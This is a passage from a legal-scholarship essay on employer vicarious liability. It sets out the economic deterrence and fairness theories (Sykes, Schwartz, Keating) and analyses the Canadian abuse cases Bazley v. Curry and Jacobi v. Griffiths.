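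The boundary also supports those who reject the economic account altogether. Neyers, in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability* (2005), argues that a justification must explain where a doctrine stops as well as where it starts. Parents are not vicariously liable for their children, nor supervisors for their subordinates, though both may be well placed to prevent harm, so deterrence cannot be the principle behind the existing law. An economist can concede this, because Sykes and Arlen were mostly asking what the law should be, and each proposed changing it. The economic theory is much weaker as an account of what courts have been doing for two centuries.

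### Whether employers respond

Weinstein had cited no evidence that liability makes employers more careful, and the models above assume that it does. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, examined whether tort liability in general deters carelessness. He collected the doubts of other scholars, who had argued that wrongdoers hardly feel the damages because insurance pays them, that much negligence is a lapse of attention that no threat can prevent, and that people do not know the law and discount small chances of large losses. Scholars had also suggested that morality, concern for one's own safety and government regulation may already provide whatever deterrence is possible.

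Schwartz found each of these objections strong in some settings and weak in others. Most homeowners and doctors paid insurance premiums that did not rise with claims, but Ford and the City of Los Angeles carried no liability insurance, and many manufacturers had policies with large deductibles or premiums tied to their claims record. A driver may look away from the road without thinking, while a firm chooses its programme for catching faulty products deliberately. Schwartz reviewed statistical and interview evidence sector by sector, including workplace injuries, car accidents, medical malpractice and New Zealand. He rejected the strong claim that tort law deters as fully as economists' models predict, but accepted the moderate claim that it deters a good deal, though less than that.

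Schwartz was asking whether tort liability deters, not whether charging an employer deters more than charging its worker alone. His reasons nevertheless favour employer liability. The threat of damages works badly on a defendant like the parcel driver, who is inattentive, short of money and probably ignorant of the law. Her employer decides in advance how many stops to put on a route and can consult its own claims record. Schwartz did not doubt employer liability itself, and two years later he wrote, in a passage that Neyers quotes, that repealing it would seem "preposterous, inconceivable" to those who think about tort law.

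Schwartz thought that economists' efforts to adjust liability rules for perfect deterrence were "likely to be socially irrelevant", given how imprecisely liability affects behaviour. In the delivery example, the company's response to proportional damages depended on whether a precaution saved it 80 cents or a dollar. Few real companies know their accident costs that closely, so charging them a third of the loss instead of a fifth may change nothing, though they would notice the difference between bearing all of the loss and bearing none.

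### Finding the baseline

The share formula needs two probabilities, and courts will rarely know the second, the driver's risk on her own errands. If that risk were 0.0006 a trip instead of 0.0008, the company's share would double from one-fifth to two-fifths. By the usual statistical test, telling those two risks apart would take about 130,000 observed trips of each kind. A motor insurer may have that many, but it would still be comparing working drivers with people who are out of work for reasons such as illness, age or a bad driving record.

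Sykes conceded most of this. He wrote that the calculation might be infeasible and that the best all-or-nothing rule might be impossible to identify case by case. He thought courts should instead choose a rule for general classes of cases, using a rough estimate of costs and benefits. This is workable where the baseline is obviously near zero, as with botched repairs and crashes on a delivery round, or where the job obviously changes nothing, as with the cousin at the wedding. The cases that reach appeal courts fall between these extremes. Classifying the ultrasound technician's case would require counting assaults in examination rooms and assaults by similar men elsewhere, and many victims of either never report them.

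## The fairness case for charging losses to the enterprise, 1996–2001

On the economic view, an employer should pay only if paying will change something, such as the care it takes or the amount of business it does. This view gives weak support to the result in *Bushey*, which Friendly based instead on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that he did not defend. Keating (1997) set out to defend that sentiment in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*. He had noticed that judges spoke mostly of fairness while scholars wrote mostly about efficiency. He cites James Henderson's study of opinions on defective products, in which judges developed fairness arguments 18 per cent more often than efficiency arguments but found it harder to explain why fairness favoured a particular result.

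### Cheap water and flooded houses

One of Keating's main examples is *Lubin v. Iowa City* (1964). The city buried its cast-iron water mains six feet down and left them there until they broke. When a break damaged the plaintiff's property, the Iowa Supreme Court held the city liable, even though waiting for breaks may well have been the sensible way to run a waterworks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has 50,000 households, that twenty water mains break each year and do $10,000 of damage each, and that preventing the breaks would cost $2 million a year. Prevention would cost ten times as much as the damage, so the city is not negligent if it lets the mains break. Under a negligence rule, every household saves the $40 a year that prevention would add to its water bill, but twenty households lose $10,000 each. If the city has to pay for the damage, water bills rise by $4, so every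 household still saves $36 and nobody loses $10,000. The mains break equally often under either rule.

Keating's argument for the second rule can be set out in six premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free and equal. To lead lives of their own choosing, they need freedom to do things that put others at some risk, and they need security against injury. A fair rule reconciles the two on terms that everyone could reasonably accept.
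2. An enterprise puts others at risk for its own benefit and that of its customers.
3. Some accidents will happen even if the enterprise takes every reasonable precaution, and a large enterprise can predict roughly how many.
4. A negligence rule leaves the cost of those accidents on the few people who happen to suffer them. They could not have predicted the loss, and it may wreck their lives.
5. An enterprise that has to pay can spread the cost in small amounts over the people who benefit from the risk.
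6. Paying therefore limits the enterprise's freedom much less than going without compensation damages the victims' security, and it puts the burden on those who have the benefit.

The conclusion is that the enterprise may reasonably impose the risk but may not reasonably refuse to pay for the harm.

The fifth premise resembles the old loss-spreading argument, but it depends on who bears the cost as well as how widely it is spread. A national insurance scheme could pay for the flooded houses at a fraction of a cent per person, but on Keating's principle that would be wrong, because most payers would never have used the city's water. The same requirement excludes the cousin at the wedding, since neither the parcel company nor its customers gained anything from whatever led to the punch.

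### Free and equal persons

The first premise, which comes from Immanuel Kant by way of the political philosopher John Rawls, is that taking a risk differs from imposing one. A climber may sensibly risk her own life for a view. It doesn't follow that she may send rocks down on the walkers below whenever her pleasure outweighs their expected injuries, because the walkers would be hurt for a pleasure that is only hers. A theory that adds up everyone's gains and losses cannot make this distinction. Keating objects that such a theory treats people as holding their lives and property in trust for the general good. He asks instead which rule each person could accept as fair.

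George Fletcher and Charles Fried had used this approach in the 1970s and concluded that what matters is whether people impose equal risks on each other. Two careful drivers endanger each other about equally, and each gains more from being free to drive than she loses from the other's driving, so neither can complain of an accident that happens without negligence. Fletcher reserved strict liability for people who impose more risk on others than others impose on them.

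Keating objects that injury ruins lives, while risk by itself seldom does. Two drivers may run equal risks, and one of them may end up paralysed. Fletcher's answer was that strict liability would only replace the risk of being hurt with the risk of having to pay. Keating accepts this for what he calls the world of acts, in which individuals occasionally and unpredictably hurt each other. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), a man trying to separate two fighting dogs raised his stick and struck someone behind him. Making him pay would have moved the bad luck from one person to another. A waterworks belongs to the world of activities, where harm is a regular cost that the enterprise can predict and put into its prices, though the householder still cannot predict it.

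### Why the principle stops at characteristic risks

The same reasoning limits what the enterprise owes. People who live near each other impose many ordinary risks on one another in roughly equal measure, so Fletcher's argument still covers those risks. The enterprise bears further responsibility only where it raises the risk above that level. Keating's example is a petrol haulier, who in some American states is strictly liable if the tanker's load explodes, but not if the tanker merely collides with a car, as any lorry might.

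George Priest, a historian of tort law, argued in 1985 that enterprise liability has no natural stopping point. Keating replies that this may be true of liability based on the ability to insure against harm or prevent it, since a manufacturer can nearly always do both better than its customers. But he argues that liability for characteristic risks ends where the risks are those of ordinary life. He admits that this line is hard to draw when several activities combine to cause an accident, as when a train hits a car at a crossing.

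Keating draws the line confidently in Friendly's example of the bar that Lane might have burned down. In his view, the Coast Guard increases drunkenness among its sailors, but the bar increases it further, so the fire is a risk of the bar's business. This is a better reason than Friendly's for not holding the Coast Guard liable to the bar, but it would not rule out liability to a pedestrian whom Lane ran over on his way back, because she did nothing to make him drunk.

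An enterprise does not owe compensation for a harm just because the harm was predictable. The National Safety Council forecast 636 deaths on American roads for the Fourth of July holiday in 1995 and counted 631, but few people would say the country did wrong by allowing people to drive. In Keating's view, an enterprise is liable only if it also controls the circumstances that lead to the harm. Iowa City alone decided how long to leave its pipes in the ground, and that decision saved the city money and caused the floods.

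### What the argument adds to *Bushey*

The Coast Guard likewise controlled its sailors, while the yard, which had agreed to let them cross its dock, did not. The Coast Guard kept its crew contented, at the yard's risk, by sparing them the closer supervision that Weinstein thought demeaning. Keating thinks the unfairness Friendly sensed was that one side benefited from a decision while the other bore the resulting losses.

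This also weakens Weinstein's circularity objection, because the argument about benefits and burdens gives a reason for paying that is separate from the comparison with ordinary life. But the separation is incomplete. Keating says in a footnote that a court attributing accidents to activities must evaluate the "character" of the enterprise, and he compares this to Ronald Dworkin's discussion of the character of chess. A judge deciding the character of a Coast Guard cutter will rely partly on her own views.

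*Bushey* is also an odd case for this theory because the victim was a company. The argument from security gets its force from physical injuries and disrupted lives, and nobody was hurt on the Gowanus Canal. That leaves the argument for aligning burdens with benefits and the argument that owners should be free to use their property without guarding it against other people's wrongs.

### Where fairness and efficiency part

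That freedom puts Keating at odds with the economists, and his favourite illustration is *Marshall v. Ranne* (1974). A neighbour's vicious boar kept coming onto a Texan's land. The Texan was an expert shot and owned two guns, but he thought shooting the boar would be unneighbourly, and it attacked him on the way to his car. The jury found him negligent for not shooting it. The court allowed him to recover, reasoning that nobody has to choose between being trapped indoors and facing a neighbour's boar. Shooting the boar was almost certainly the cheapest precaution, much as locks on the valves were in Friendly's case. Keating concludes that the law often doesn't require victims to take the cheapest precaution, and is right not to.

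The two theories also differ when liability would prevent no accidents. If the enterprise would carry on as before, as the waterworks would, the economic case for charging it largely disappears, while Keating's is unaffected. Keating wrote in 2001 that a judge who thinks only of prevention will tend to place an act within the scope of employment only if she can imagine a precaution that liability might induce, but a judge persuaded by fairness may include the act anyway.

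In other cases, fairness supports less liability than efficiency does. Sykes wanted the government to pay when an officer in a bar could easily have restrained a drunken enlisted man and did not. The benefit-and-burden argument supports that result only if military service had raised the risk. The theories also differ when a business adds only part of the risk, as the delivery company did by adding a fifth. Keating's emphasis on proportion seems to favour charging the company a fifth of the loss, but Friendly's test, which he adopts, makes the company pay all or none of it.

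He keeps the other two reasons for enterprise liability. He expects the enterprise will usually be best placed to control its characteristic risks and often best placed to insure against them. He asks only that fairness prevail when the three reasons conflict.

### Objections

Keating's argument requires only that an enterprise benefit from its activity, not that it make a profit, so it can cover the Coast Guard. Rabin lists a profit-based theory among the older explanations of vicarious liability, which Thomas Baty, a hostile writer, refuted one after another in 1916. In 2001 Keating cited the court's reasoning about the benefits of police power in *Mary M.* The argument works for a government, because its taxpayers are roughly the people it serves. A charity is a harder case, because its donors may get nothing back, and if it pays damages, the people it helps may receive less. In 1999 the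 Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether non-profit bodies should be treated differently.

Victims sometimes benefit from the activity that injures them. The owner of a flooded house drinks the city's water, and Lisa M. went to the hospital for treatment. Keating agrees that sharing in an activity can change what is fair. When victims and injurers are all drivers, for example, he thinks a no-fault insurance scheme with lower damages suits them better than full liability, and he suggests that workers' compensation may be similar. Other kinds of benefit are not enough to change what is fair. Lisa M. gained from the scan, but so did every other patient, and the hospital saved money on all of them by not putting a second person in the room. She alone was harmed as a result, and she could never expect to impose a similar risk on the hospital.

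The yard is a more awkward example because the government was paying it to overhaul the ship, and the yard could have charged more for the danger. Keating's general answer is that the terms on which people expose each other to injury are a matter of justice and should not depend on bargaining power. That is persuasive when the injured party is a patient, but less so when two organizations have negotiated a contract about damage to a dock.

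A shopkeeper with one assistant cannot predict that the assistant will hit a customer, and has few sales over which to spread the damages. On Keating's account, the shopkeeper belongs to the world of acts. Keating replies that liability insurance can move people into the world of activities. It can do so if there are enough similar and independent risks, if policies are cheap enough to write and monitor, and if most of those who create the risk buy one. Many householders' policies now cover injuries by the family dog, so an owner like the one in *Brown v. Kendall* with such a policy would today share the cost with other dog owners.

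Keating accepts a surprising consequence of this reply, that the availability of insurance affects what a person morally owes. The reply also fits the law imperfectly, because courts hold small employers liable without asking whether they could have insured.

Theorists of corrective justice hold that tort law exists to undo wrongs between one person and another, so they object to charging an enterprise that has done no wrong. Fletcher thought that spreading losses belonged to distributive justice, the sharing out of goods across society, and Ernest Weinrib argued that insurance has nothing to do with the relationship between someone who does harm and the person who suffers it. Keating answers that his principle charges an enterprise for choosing to create the risk, not for being rich. He places the principle under a third kind of justice that Aristotle described, the proportional matching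 of burdens and benefits. On this view, the wrong lies in refusing to pay for the harm. Lawyers call this conditional fault, because the conduct is acceptable only if the actor compensates those it injures.

Weinrib could reply that a refusal to pay is wrong only if the enterprise already owed the money, which is the point in dispute. Keating's premises give a reason for the debt, but the fifth concerns how widely the enterprise can spread the loss. Someone who thinks this has no bearing on what an injurer owes a victim will not accept that premise.

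Keating's argument also has the same gap as Friendly's and Calabresi's, because it applies equally to accidents in which the employee was careful too, even though the employer owes nothing for those. He points out that vicarious liability takes its standards from the rest of tort law and exists to make ordinary rights effective against employees who cannot pay. That is accurate, but his own principle would extend liability further than the doctrine does.

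### Rabin's doubts and Keating's second article

A year before Keating's first article, Rabin gave fairness nearly the opposite role. He described the rise of enterprise liability as a move from corrective justice to "collective justice", which concerns what arrangement is best for society as a whole. On his account, judges' sense of fairness between the two parties had held the theory back.

Rabin's main evidence was *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court held that asbestos manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn of dangers discovered only after they had sold the product. Rabin thought the decision sound as a way to spread losses and encourage research into hidden dangers. But many people thought it unjust to blame a company for what it had no reason to know, and two years later the court confined the ruling to asbestos. Keating quotes the decision's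 remark that those who profit should bear the cost as a statement of the fairness principle.

Keating's premises can explain the retreat, though he does not use them that way. A company cannot predict the cost of a danger that nobody knows about, so it cannot include that cost in the price, and by the time the claims arrive, the customers who benefited will have paid too little. Employers rarely have this excuse, since they have always known that some drivers crash and some employees lose their tempers.

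Rabin also argued that the theory's two policy aims can conflict. Tobacco companies can spread the cost of lung cancer far better than smokers can, but (leaving addiction aside) the smoker is better placed to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Juries had consistently sided with the industry. Keating's principle reaches the same result for a different reason, since it counts a risk that someone knowingly and freely takes on as part of that person's own activity. In 2001 he reasoned similarly that because a steak knife has to be sharp to be useful, the cut belongs to the cook's activity and not the manufacturer's. This partly answers Schwartz's complaint about knife sellers.

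By 1996 Rabin thought the ideology of enterprise liability was "perhaps in a state of eclipse", as legislatures limited damages and narrowed the rules on who pays them. In a 2001 article, Keating attacked one source of the decline, the way lawyers classify the law. A draft of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* presented negligence as the general principle and strict liability as a set of special cases. Keating warned that judges who accept this view will read each special case narrowly, including the scope of employment. The draft also described strict liability as liability for an activity's characteristic risks, which he took as a tacit admission that enterprise theory had already shaped the law.

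## Bazley v. Curry and Jacobi v. Griffiths, 1999

Enterprise risk theory had more success in Canada than in the United States. On 17 June 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada made it the test of employer liability for deliberate wrongs, in two cases about men who had sexually abused children they met through their work. All seven justices accepted the test. They held the employer liable in *Bazley* but, by four votes to three, not in *Jacobi*.

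### The children's home

The Children's Foundation, a non-profit body, ran two residential homes in British Columbia for emotionally troubled children aged six to twelve. It took the place of their parents, so its staff did everything a parent would do, including bathing the children and putting them to bed. It hired a man named Curry for its Vancouver home, not knowing that he was a paedophile. When it checked, the people it consulted said he was suitable. Over some months he used bath time and bedtime to abuse a boy named Patrick Bazley. After a complaint, the Foundation investigated, confirmed that Curry had abused a child in one of its homes, and dismissed him at once. In 1992 a court convicted him on 19 counts, two of them concerning Bazley.

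Bazley sued the Foundation. The parties asked the courts to assume that it had not been negligent and to decide whether it was still vicariously liable. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada, held that it was.

### Modes and independent acts

Both sides accepted the usual test, from a treatise by John Salmond. It makes an employer liable for acts it authorized, and for unauthorized acts so closely connected with authorized ones that a court may regard them as "modes", though improper modes, of doing them. For example, a parcel driver who looks at her phone is still delivering parcels, but improperly.

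Justice Lowry, the first judge to hear Bazley's claim, thought the formula covered Curry. The Foundation had authorized him to put the boy to bed, and he committed the abuse while doing so. The Foundation replied that abusing a child is a separate act, not a way of putting him to bed. McLachlin objected that the formula gives no criterion for choosing between these descriptions. Salmond's later editors had suggested that a wrong done on the premises, in working hours and in close connection with the work should put the burden on the employer to show that it was not responsible. She pointed out that nobody had said what the employer would need to show.

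The English Court of Appeal had recently faced the same choice in *S.T. v. North Yorkshire County Council*, where a teacher had sexually assaulted a mentally handicapped pupil on a school trip abroad. The English judges called the assault an independent act and found for the council. McLachlin answered that they had reached this result by describing the assault without mentioning the teacher's duty to supervise and care for vulnerable students on the trip. She cited the English scholar P. S. Atiyah, who had written in 1967 that conduct can be described correctly at several levels of generality, none of which is necessarily the right one.

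The English decision was also hard to reconcile with the law on theft. Courts had held employers liable for a solicitor's clerk who defrauded a client and for a postal clerk who stole, though neither was doing his job in any ordinary sense. Justice Wilkinson, the trial judge in *Jacobi*, said that the law should surely not hold society to a higher standard for looking after its jewellery than for looking after its children.

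### Precedent, then policy

McLachlin replaced the argument about whether a wrong was a "mode" of doing an authorized act with a two-step test. A court should first look for precedents that clearly settle the case. If there are none, it should decide whether to impose liability by considering what vicarious liability is for.

No precedent settled Bazley's claim, but Justice McLachlin sorted the earlier cases into three groups. In the first, the employee had been furthering the employer's aims. In the second, the work had created friction, as with nightclub bouncers, a furniture repossessor and teachers disciplining pupils. The third concerned dishonest employees, whose thefts neither served the employer nor arose from friction. She concluded, admittedly with hindsight, that in all three groups the employer's enterprise had created the risk that produced the wrong.

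McLachlin cited *Warren v. Henlys* (1948), in which an employer escaped liability for a vengeful assault, as an example of a random act unconnected with the business. But the assailant was a petrol station attendant who had quarrelled with a customer about paying. Traynor would have called the assault a risk of the enterprise, and it looks very like the friction cases in McLachlin's own second group.

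McLachlin then gave two reasons for making employers pay. The first is a just and practical remedy. A victim needs a defendant who can pay, but she thought compensation must also be fair, and that it was fair here because the employer had put the risk into the community. She added that employers can often spread the loss through prices and insurance, but treated this only as support for a principle that did not depend on it. Her reasoning is close to Keating's, but does not rely on his account of free and equal persons.

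Her second reason was deterrence. Like Sharkey later, she thought that the difficulty of proving negligence leaves employers with too little reason to take care, and Wilkinson had noted that in abuse cases the evidence is often missing or long gone. An employer can also defeat a negligence claim by showing that it followed the ordinary practice of its industry or took reasonable care, even if it could have done more. If it must pay anyway, it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have blamed it for omitting, such as a second adult at bath time. McLachlin offered no evidence that employers respond this way, and said only that liability "may" have this effect.

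McLachlin argued that the same two reasons, fairness and deterrence, explain where liability stops. If a man attacks his wife's lover, a colleague, in the staff lounge, holding the employer liable would be unfair and would prevent nothing. The employer would become "an involuntary insurer". Her claim about prevention does not always hold, because an employer can sometimes cheaply stop a wrong that it did nothing to cause, as Sykes's example of the officer in the bar showed. Fairness therefore has to be the main reason for the limit. McLachlin did not say which reason should prevail when they conflict, and at one point wrote that a connection could justify liability on the basis of fair allocation "and/or" deterrence.

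Another of her examples is a security guard who sets a fire for his own amusement. She thought it clear that his employer would not be liable. But the job may leave him alone in the building at night with the keys, while another arsonist would have to break in. If opportunity matters as much as she went on to say, the guard's employer has a weaker defence than the husband's employer.

### Material increase in risk

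McLachlin drew from these reasons the test of whether the employer's enterprise, and the power it gave the employee, "materially increased the risk" of the wrong. The job must have contributed significantly. It is not enough that the wrong would not have happened without the job, because almost any job could meet that condition.

She illustrated this with a series of jobs. An employee who spends brief periods with children may pose a risk not much greater than a stranger. The risk is higher if his employer lets him be alone with a child for long periods, and higher again if he supervises bathing or using the toilet. She compared the employee's risk with a stranger's, much as Friendly compared an enterprise's risks with those of the community in general.

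McLachlin told judges to confront openly whether the employer should be liable, and not to hide the decision behind phrases such as "scope of employment". Weinstein had wanted the same candour. Her next instruction is partly circular, since it makes the fundamental question whether the wrong is related closely enough to authorized conduct "to justify the imposition of vicarious liability". The content comes from the sentence that follows, which requires a significant connection between the wrong and a risk that the employer created or enhanced. For deliberate wrongs she listed five factors that help to judge the connection:

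- *The opportunity the enterprise gave the employee to abuse his power.* Any caretaker in a school has some opportunity to harm a pupil. Curry had far more, because his duties put him alone with undressed children behind closed doors.
- *How far the wrong may have furthered the employer's aims.* An employee is more likely to do something that helps the business. The purpose test survives here as evidence of risk, which is the place Young B. Smith had given it in 1923.
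- *How far the wrong was related to friction, confrontation or intimacy inherent in the enterprise.* Lynch's fight with the grocer over shelf space is an example of friction. Bathing a child is an example of intimacy.
- *The extent of the employee's power over the victim.* McLachlin reasoned that the more an enterprise needs its staff to exercise authority, the more fairly a court can ascribe an abuse of that authority to the employer.
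- *The vulnerability of potential victims to a wrongful use of that power.* A young child may submit without being able to complain effectively.

The list of factors is open, and the factors have no fixed weights. The first, fourth and fifth all concern power, so a judge who simply counted factors could count one fact three times. McLachlin warned against applying the test mechanically. Curry's abuse of a child could not further the aims of a children's home, which weighed against liability, but the court still held the Foundation liable.

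Werdegar's reasoning about the ultrasound technician's motive would fail this test. McLachlin wrote that requiring or permitting an employee to touch a client's intimate areas may in itself raise the risk of sexual touching, just as letting an employee handle large sums may raise the risk of embezzlement. A Canadian judge would also have considered the closed room, the patient's vulnerability and her dependence on the technician's word, and would very probably have held the hospital liable.

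### Time and place

An employer is not liable for an assault just because it happened at work during working hours, since the assault may have nothing to do with the work. McLachlin gives the example of a random attack by an employee that happens to take place on the premises. The employer could do little to prevent such an attack short of closing down or dismissing everyone.

Time and place can still count in the employer's favour, because a wrong committed elsewhere and after hours tends to suggest that the employment did not raise the risk. This asymmetry makes sense as a rule of evidence, since many things that happen at work have no connection with it, while most risks that a job creates arise during the job. But there are exceptions. The Navy's drinking parties on Guam made Maine dangerous, though the crash happened on a public road, and an adult who wins a child's trust at work can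 exploit it anywhere.

### What *Bazley* owes to *Bushey*

McLachlin did not cite *Bushey*. Her few American authorities were Sykes's 1988 article, a passage from the treatise *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, Laski's essay, and Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Friendly had borrowed his appeal to practical sense from the dissent in *Palsgraf*. For the central idea, McLachlin relied on John Fleming's Australian textbook. Fleming wrote that courts should measure the risks that "may fairly be regarded as typical of the enterprise".

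This is nearly Friendly's formula, with "typical" in place of "characteristic", and Fleming distinguished it from foresight in negligence just as Friendly had. McLachlin's example of the man in the staff lounge closely resembles Friendly's example of the sailor who shoots his wife's lover. The resemblance does not prove borrowing, because the idea had been in circulation since the 1920s and Harper and James had put it in similar words before either judge did.

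The two opinions also justify the rule differently. Friendly relied on a sentiment, while McLachlin accepted prevention and compensation as reasons and added a claim about fairness. She cited Sykes for the idea that an enterprise should internalize the full cost of its operation, including potential torts, but did not use his calculation of how much risk the business added or his comparison with an employee out of work.

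McLachlin's baseline raises a problem that Sykes's comparison would have exposed. The Foundation took Bazley in when, as she noted, nobody else seemed ready or able. Without its home he would have lived somewhere else, perhaps in another institution with similar dangers. Curry's job raised the risk enormously compared with a stranger in the street, but the Foundation may have raised it very little, or even lowered it, compared with the other places a troubled child might have gone. McLachlin did not consider this second comparison. A defender of her approach can answer, as Sykes did about his two department stores, that comparing one home with another would let them all escape liability.

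### No exemption for charities

The Foundation argued that courts should exempt non-profit organizations, whatever the general rule. It said that liability was unfair to organizations doing needed public work, that they could not supervise volunteers as a company supervises staff, and that many would have to close because they could not raise prices or easily insure against claims of sexual abuse.

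McLachlin accepted that the work was valuable but also considered the child's position. The Foundation had put him in Curry's intimate care and, of the two, it had created the risk. She rejected the argument that using volunteers reduced an organization's responsibility for its operations or its control over them. Others argued that liability could force charities to close. In her view, this made injured children bear the loss so that other people could use the charity's services, which she said "smacks of crass and unsubstantiated utilitarianism". The province was already paying the Foundation to look after children like Bazley, so in this case the public could probably absorb the cost. If charities needed protection, legislatures could provide it.

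The argument that liability would force charities to close has a stronger version than the one McLachlin dismissed. Unlike a parcel company, a charity collects little of the value of its work in prices. If it must pay for the harm and nobody pays it for the good, it may do too little of its work, which is the problem Kramer and Sykes saw in making cities liable. This is a reason to pay charities more, but it does not show why the abused child should bear the shortfall. McLachlin's reply is strongest where a government buys the service and weakest for a club that lives on donations, and Jacobi concerned a club.

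### The boys' and girls' club

*Jacobi v. Griffiths* is the usual name for the Supreme Court of Canada's *G.T.-J. et al. v. Griffiths et al* (1999). Harry Griffiths was programme director of the Boys' and Girls' Club of Vernon, British Columbia, a non-profit that provided recreation for children. He organized and supervised the activities, encouraged children to take part, and was expected to develop a "rapport" with them. He sexually assaulted two children, aged 13 and 11, from the same unsettled home. All but one of the assaults happened away from the club and outside working hours. The trial judge, Wilkinson, held the club vicariously liable, but the province's Court of Appeal reversed the decision.

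Justice Ian Binnie, writing for the majority, agreed with the Court of Appeal. He restated the theory in McLachlin's terms. An employer may be liable because it innocently "introduced the seeds of the potential problem into the community" or made an existing risk worse, but only if its enterprise materially increased the risk of the harm that happened. He concluded that this club had not done so:

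- The club gave Griffiths only a slight opportunity to abuse whatever power he had. Its activities were public, and he could abuse the children only by subverting that feature of them.
- A chain of several links ran from the club's programme to the assaults, and none of the links was an inevitable or natural outgrowth of the one before.
- Non-profit bodies had no exemption, but liability without fault might not achieve effective compensation or deterrence when the defendant was not a business.

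McLachlin dissented, joined by Justices L'Heureux-Dubé and Bastarache. In her view, the club had not only introduced Griffiths to the children but also given him a position of trust and influence and encouraged him to form close relationships with young people who were easy to exploit. The assaults grew out of those relationships, so she thought it mattered little that most of them took place away from the club. The law firm Emond Harnden wrote of the two rulings that the justices described the test unanimously and then "split badly on its application".

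| Factor | Curry at the children's home | Griffiths at the club |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Alone with children at bath time and bedtime | Group activities in public |
| Employer's aims | Not furthered | Not furthered |
| Friction or intimacy | Intimate physical care | Rapport, but no physical care |
| Power | That of a parent | That of a leader and mentor |
| Vulnerability | Troubled children living in the home | Children from an unsettled home |

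The victims' case against the club is plainly weaker than the case in Bazley on opportunity and intimacy, somewhat weaker on power, and hardly weaker on vulnerability. Because the factors carry no weights, the list does not settle whether these differences are enough to defeat liability. In Bazley, McLachlin found it difficult to imagine a job with a greater risk of child abuse than Curry's, but added that later cases need not reach the same level for the employer to be liable. Jacobi, decided the same day, was the first case to test that remark, and she dissented.

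Binnie's argument from the chain of links between the job and the assaults is the least convincing part of his reasoning. Curry also proceeded by small steps over several months. The number of steps between a job and a wrong does not measure how much more likely the job made the wrong, and "inevitable" is a far stricter standard than a material increase in risk. The steps matter only if they show that the club's contribution to the risk had faded, which they may show here. A child can come to trust a neighbour, a coach or a friend's father, and any of them might invite the child home, so the danger Griffiths posed at his home was closer to an ordinary risk of life than the danger Curry posed in the bathroom. A dissenter can answer that no organization vouches for neighbours to troubled children.

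The justices also gave policy different roles. In *Bazley*, a material increase in risk showed that liability would serve the aims of compensation and deterrence. In *Jacobi*, Binnie treated those aims as a second phase of the inquiry, which left room to ask whether liability would in fact serve them. A small club may have little money to pay damages, and one way to avoid all further risk is to stop offering recreation to children. This comes close to restoring, as a matter of degree, the distinction between nonprofit and commercial employers that the whole court had refused to make into a rule. The Anglican Church of Canada, which had intervened in *Bazley*, still saw danger in the rulings, judging by the title of its *church leader says court rulings could jeopardize church work*.

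*Jacobi* also affects later cases, because a court must first look for a clear precedent. The majority approved a decision refusing to hold a school board liable for a janitor's abuse of a pupil, as the Supreme Court of Canada noted in *E.D.G. v. Hammer* in 2003. *Jacobi* is still disputed. In November 2026 the Supreme Court heard *H.N. v. Board of Education of School District No. 61*, in which the claimant had asked the court below to depart from *Jacobi*.

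### How generally to describe the job

McLachlin had criticized the English judges for letting the outcome depend on how they described an act, but the outcome in *Jacobi* depended on how the justices described a job. They could accurately describe Griffiths's job as running group recreation in a public building, which barely raised the risk of an assault in his house, or as winning the confidence of vulnerable children, which raised it a good deal.

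Better evidence would not remove the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people run group activities for children's clubs and two of them abuse a child they met there. Another 1,000 do the same work but must also befriend troubled children individually, and two of them abuse a child. Among similar adults without such a job, the rate is two in 10,000. A judge who describes the defendant as a club worker will put his risk at four in 11,000, or about 3.6 in 10,000, and attribute 45 per cent of it to the job. A judge who describes him as a mentor of troubled children will put it at 20 in 10,000 and attribute 90 per cent to the job. In the delivery example, full liability was the better choice when the business added more than half the expected loss. By that test, the second judge would hold the employer liable and the first would not, even though they used the same data.

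The narrower description is better here, because the duty to befriend children changes the risk and the wider description averages out that change. However, a judge cannot simply prefer the narrowest description. "A man who invites children from an unsettled home to his house in order to abuse them" is narrower still, but it describes Griffiths's plan, not his job. McLachlin repeatedly asked what the employer had required, permitted or encouraged the employee to do. Her wording suggests that a court should include every feature of the work that the employer chose and that affects the danger, and leave out whatever the employee added. This also suits her aim of deterrence, because an employer can change the duties it sets.

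The rule includes the teacher's care of handicapped pupils on the school trip abroad in the description, as McLachlin wanted. It also includes Curry's duties of bathing children and putting them to bed, so the Foundation loses on any fair account of what it asked him to do. The rule would have narrowed the disagreement over Griffiths but not ended it. His instruction to build rapport belongs in the description because the club gave it. His invitations to his house do not, unless the club knew of such contact and tolerated it. The remaining question is whether telling a man to befriend children in a public building makes him much more likely to abuse one somewhere else.

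Whether a job materially increased the risk of abuse is a question of fact, and the justices had no figures on it. McLachlin quoted Fleming's remark that no statistical measurement is possible in this field, and in *Bazley* she called it "obvious" that giving an employee the opportunity to abuse a child may raise the risk. It was obvious for Curry, but for Griffiths, seven judges with the same facts and the same test relied on their own sense of how such abuse comes about. They also had no agreed figure for how large an increase counts as material.

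## Canadian and Australian courts after Bazley, 2003–2026

The seven justices of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on a test in *Bazley* but split over it in *Jacobi*, so later judges had to decide how much a job must add to a risk before the employer is liable. Canadian judges did this case by case, almost always without figures, and came to look mainly at whether the job had given the employee power over the victim. The High Court of Australia declined to adopt enterprise risk theory in 2016, but it told judges to look for much the same facts.

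### A janitor, a priest and a taxi driver

In 1978 a public school in North Vancouver gave a Grade 3 pupil, E.D.G., the job of cleaning the blackboard brushes in the boiler room. The night janitor, Hammer, took her into a storage area next door, locked it and assaulted her. He did this at least twenty times over two years. She came from the Burrard reserve, where the band taught children not to question school staff. She once asked her teacher for a different job, without saying why, and the teacher refused.

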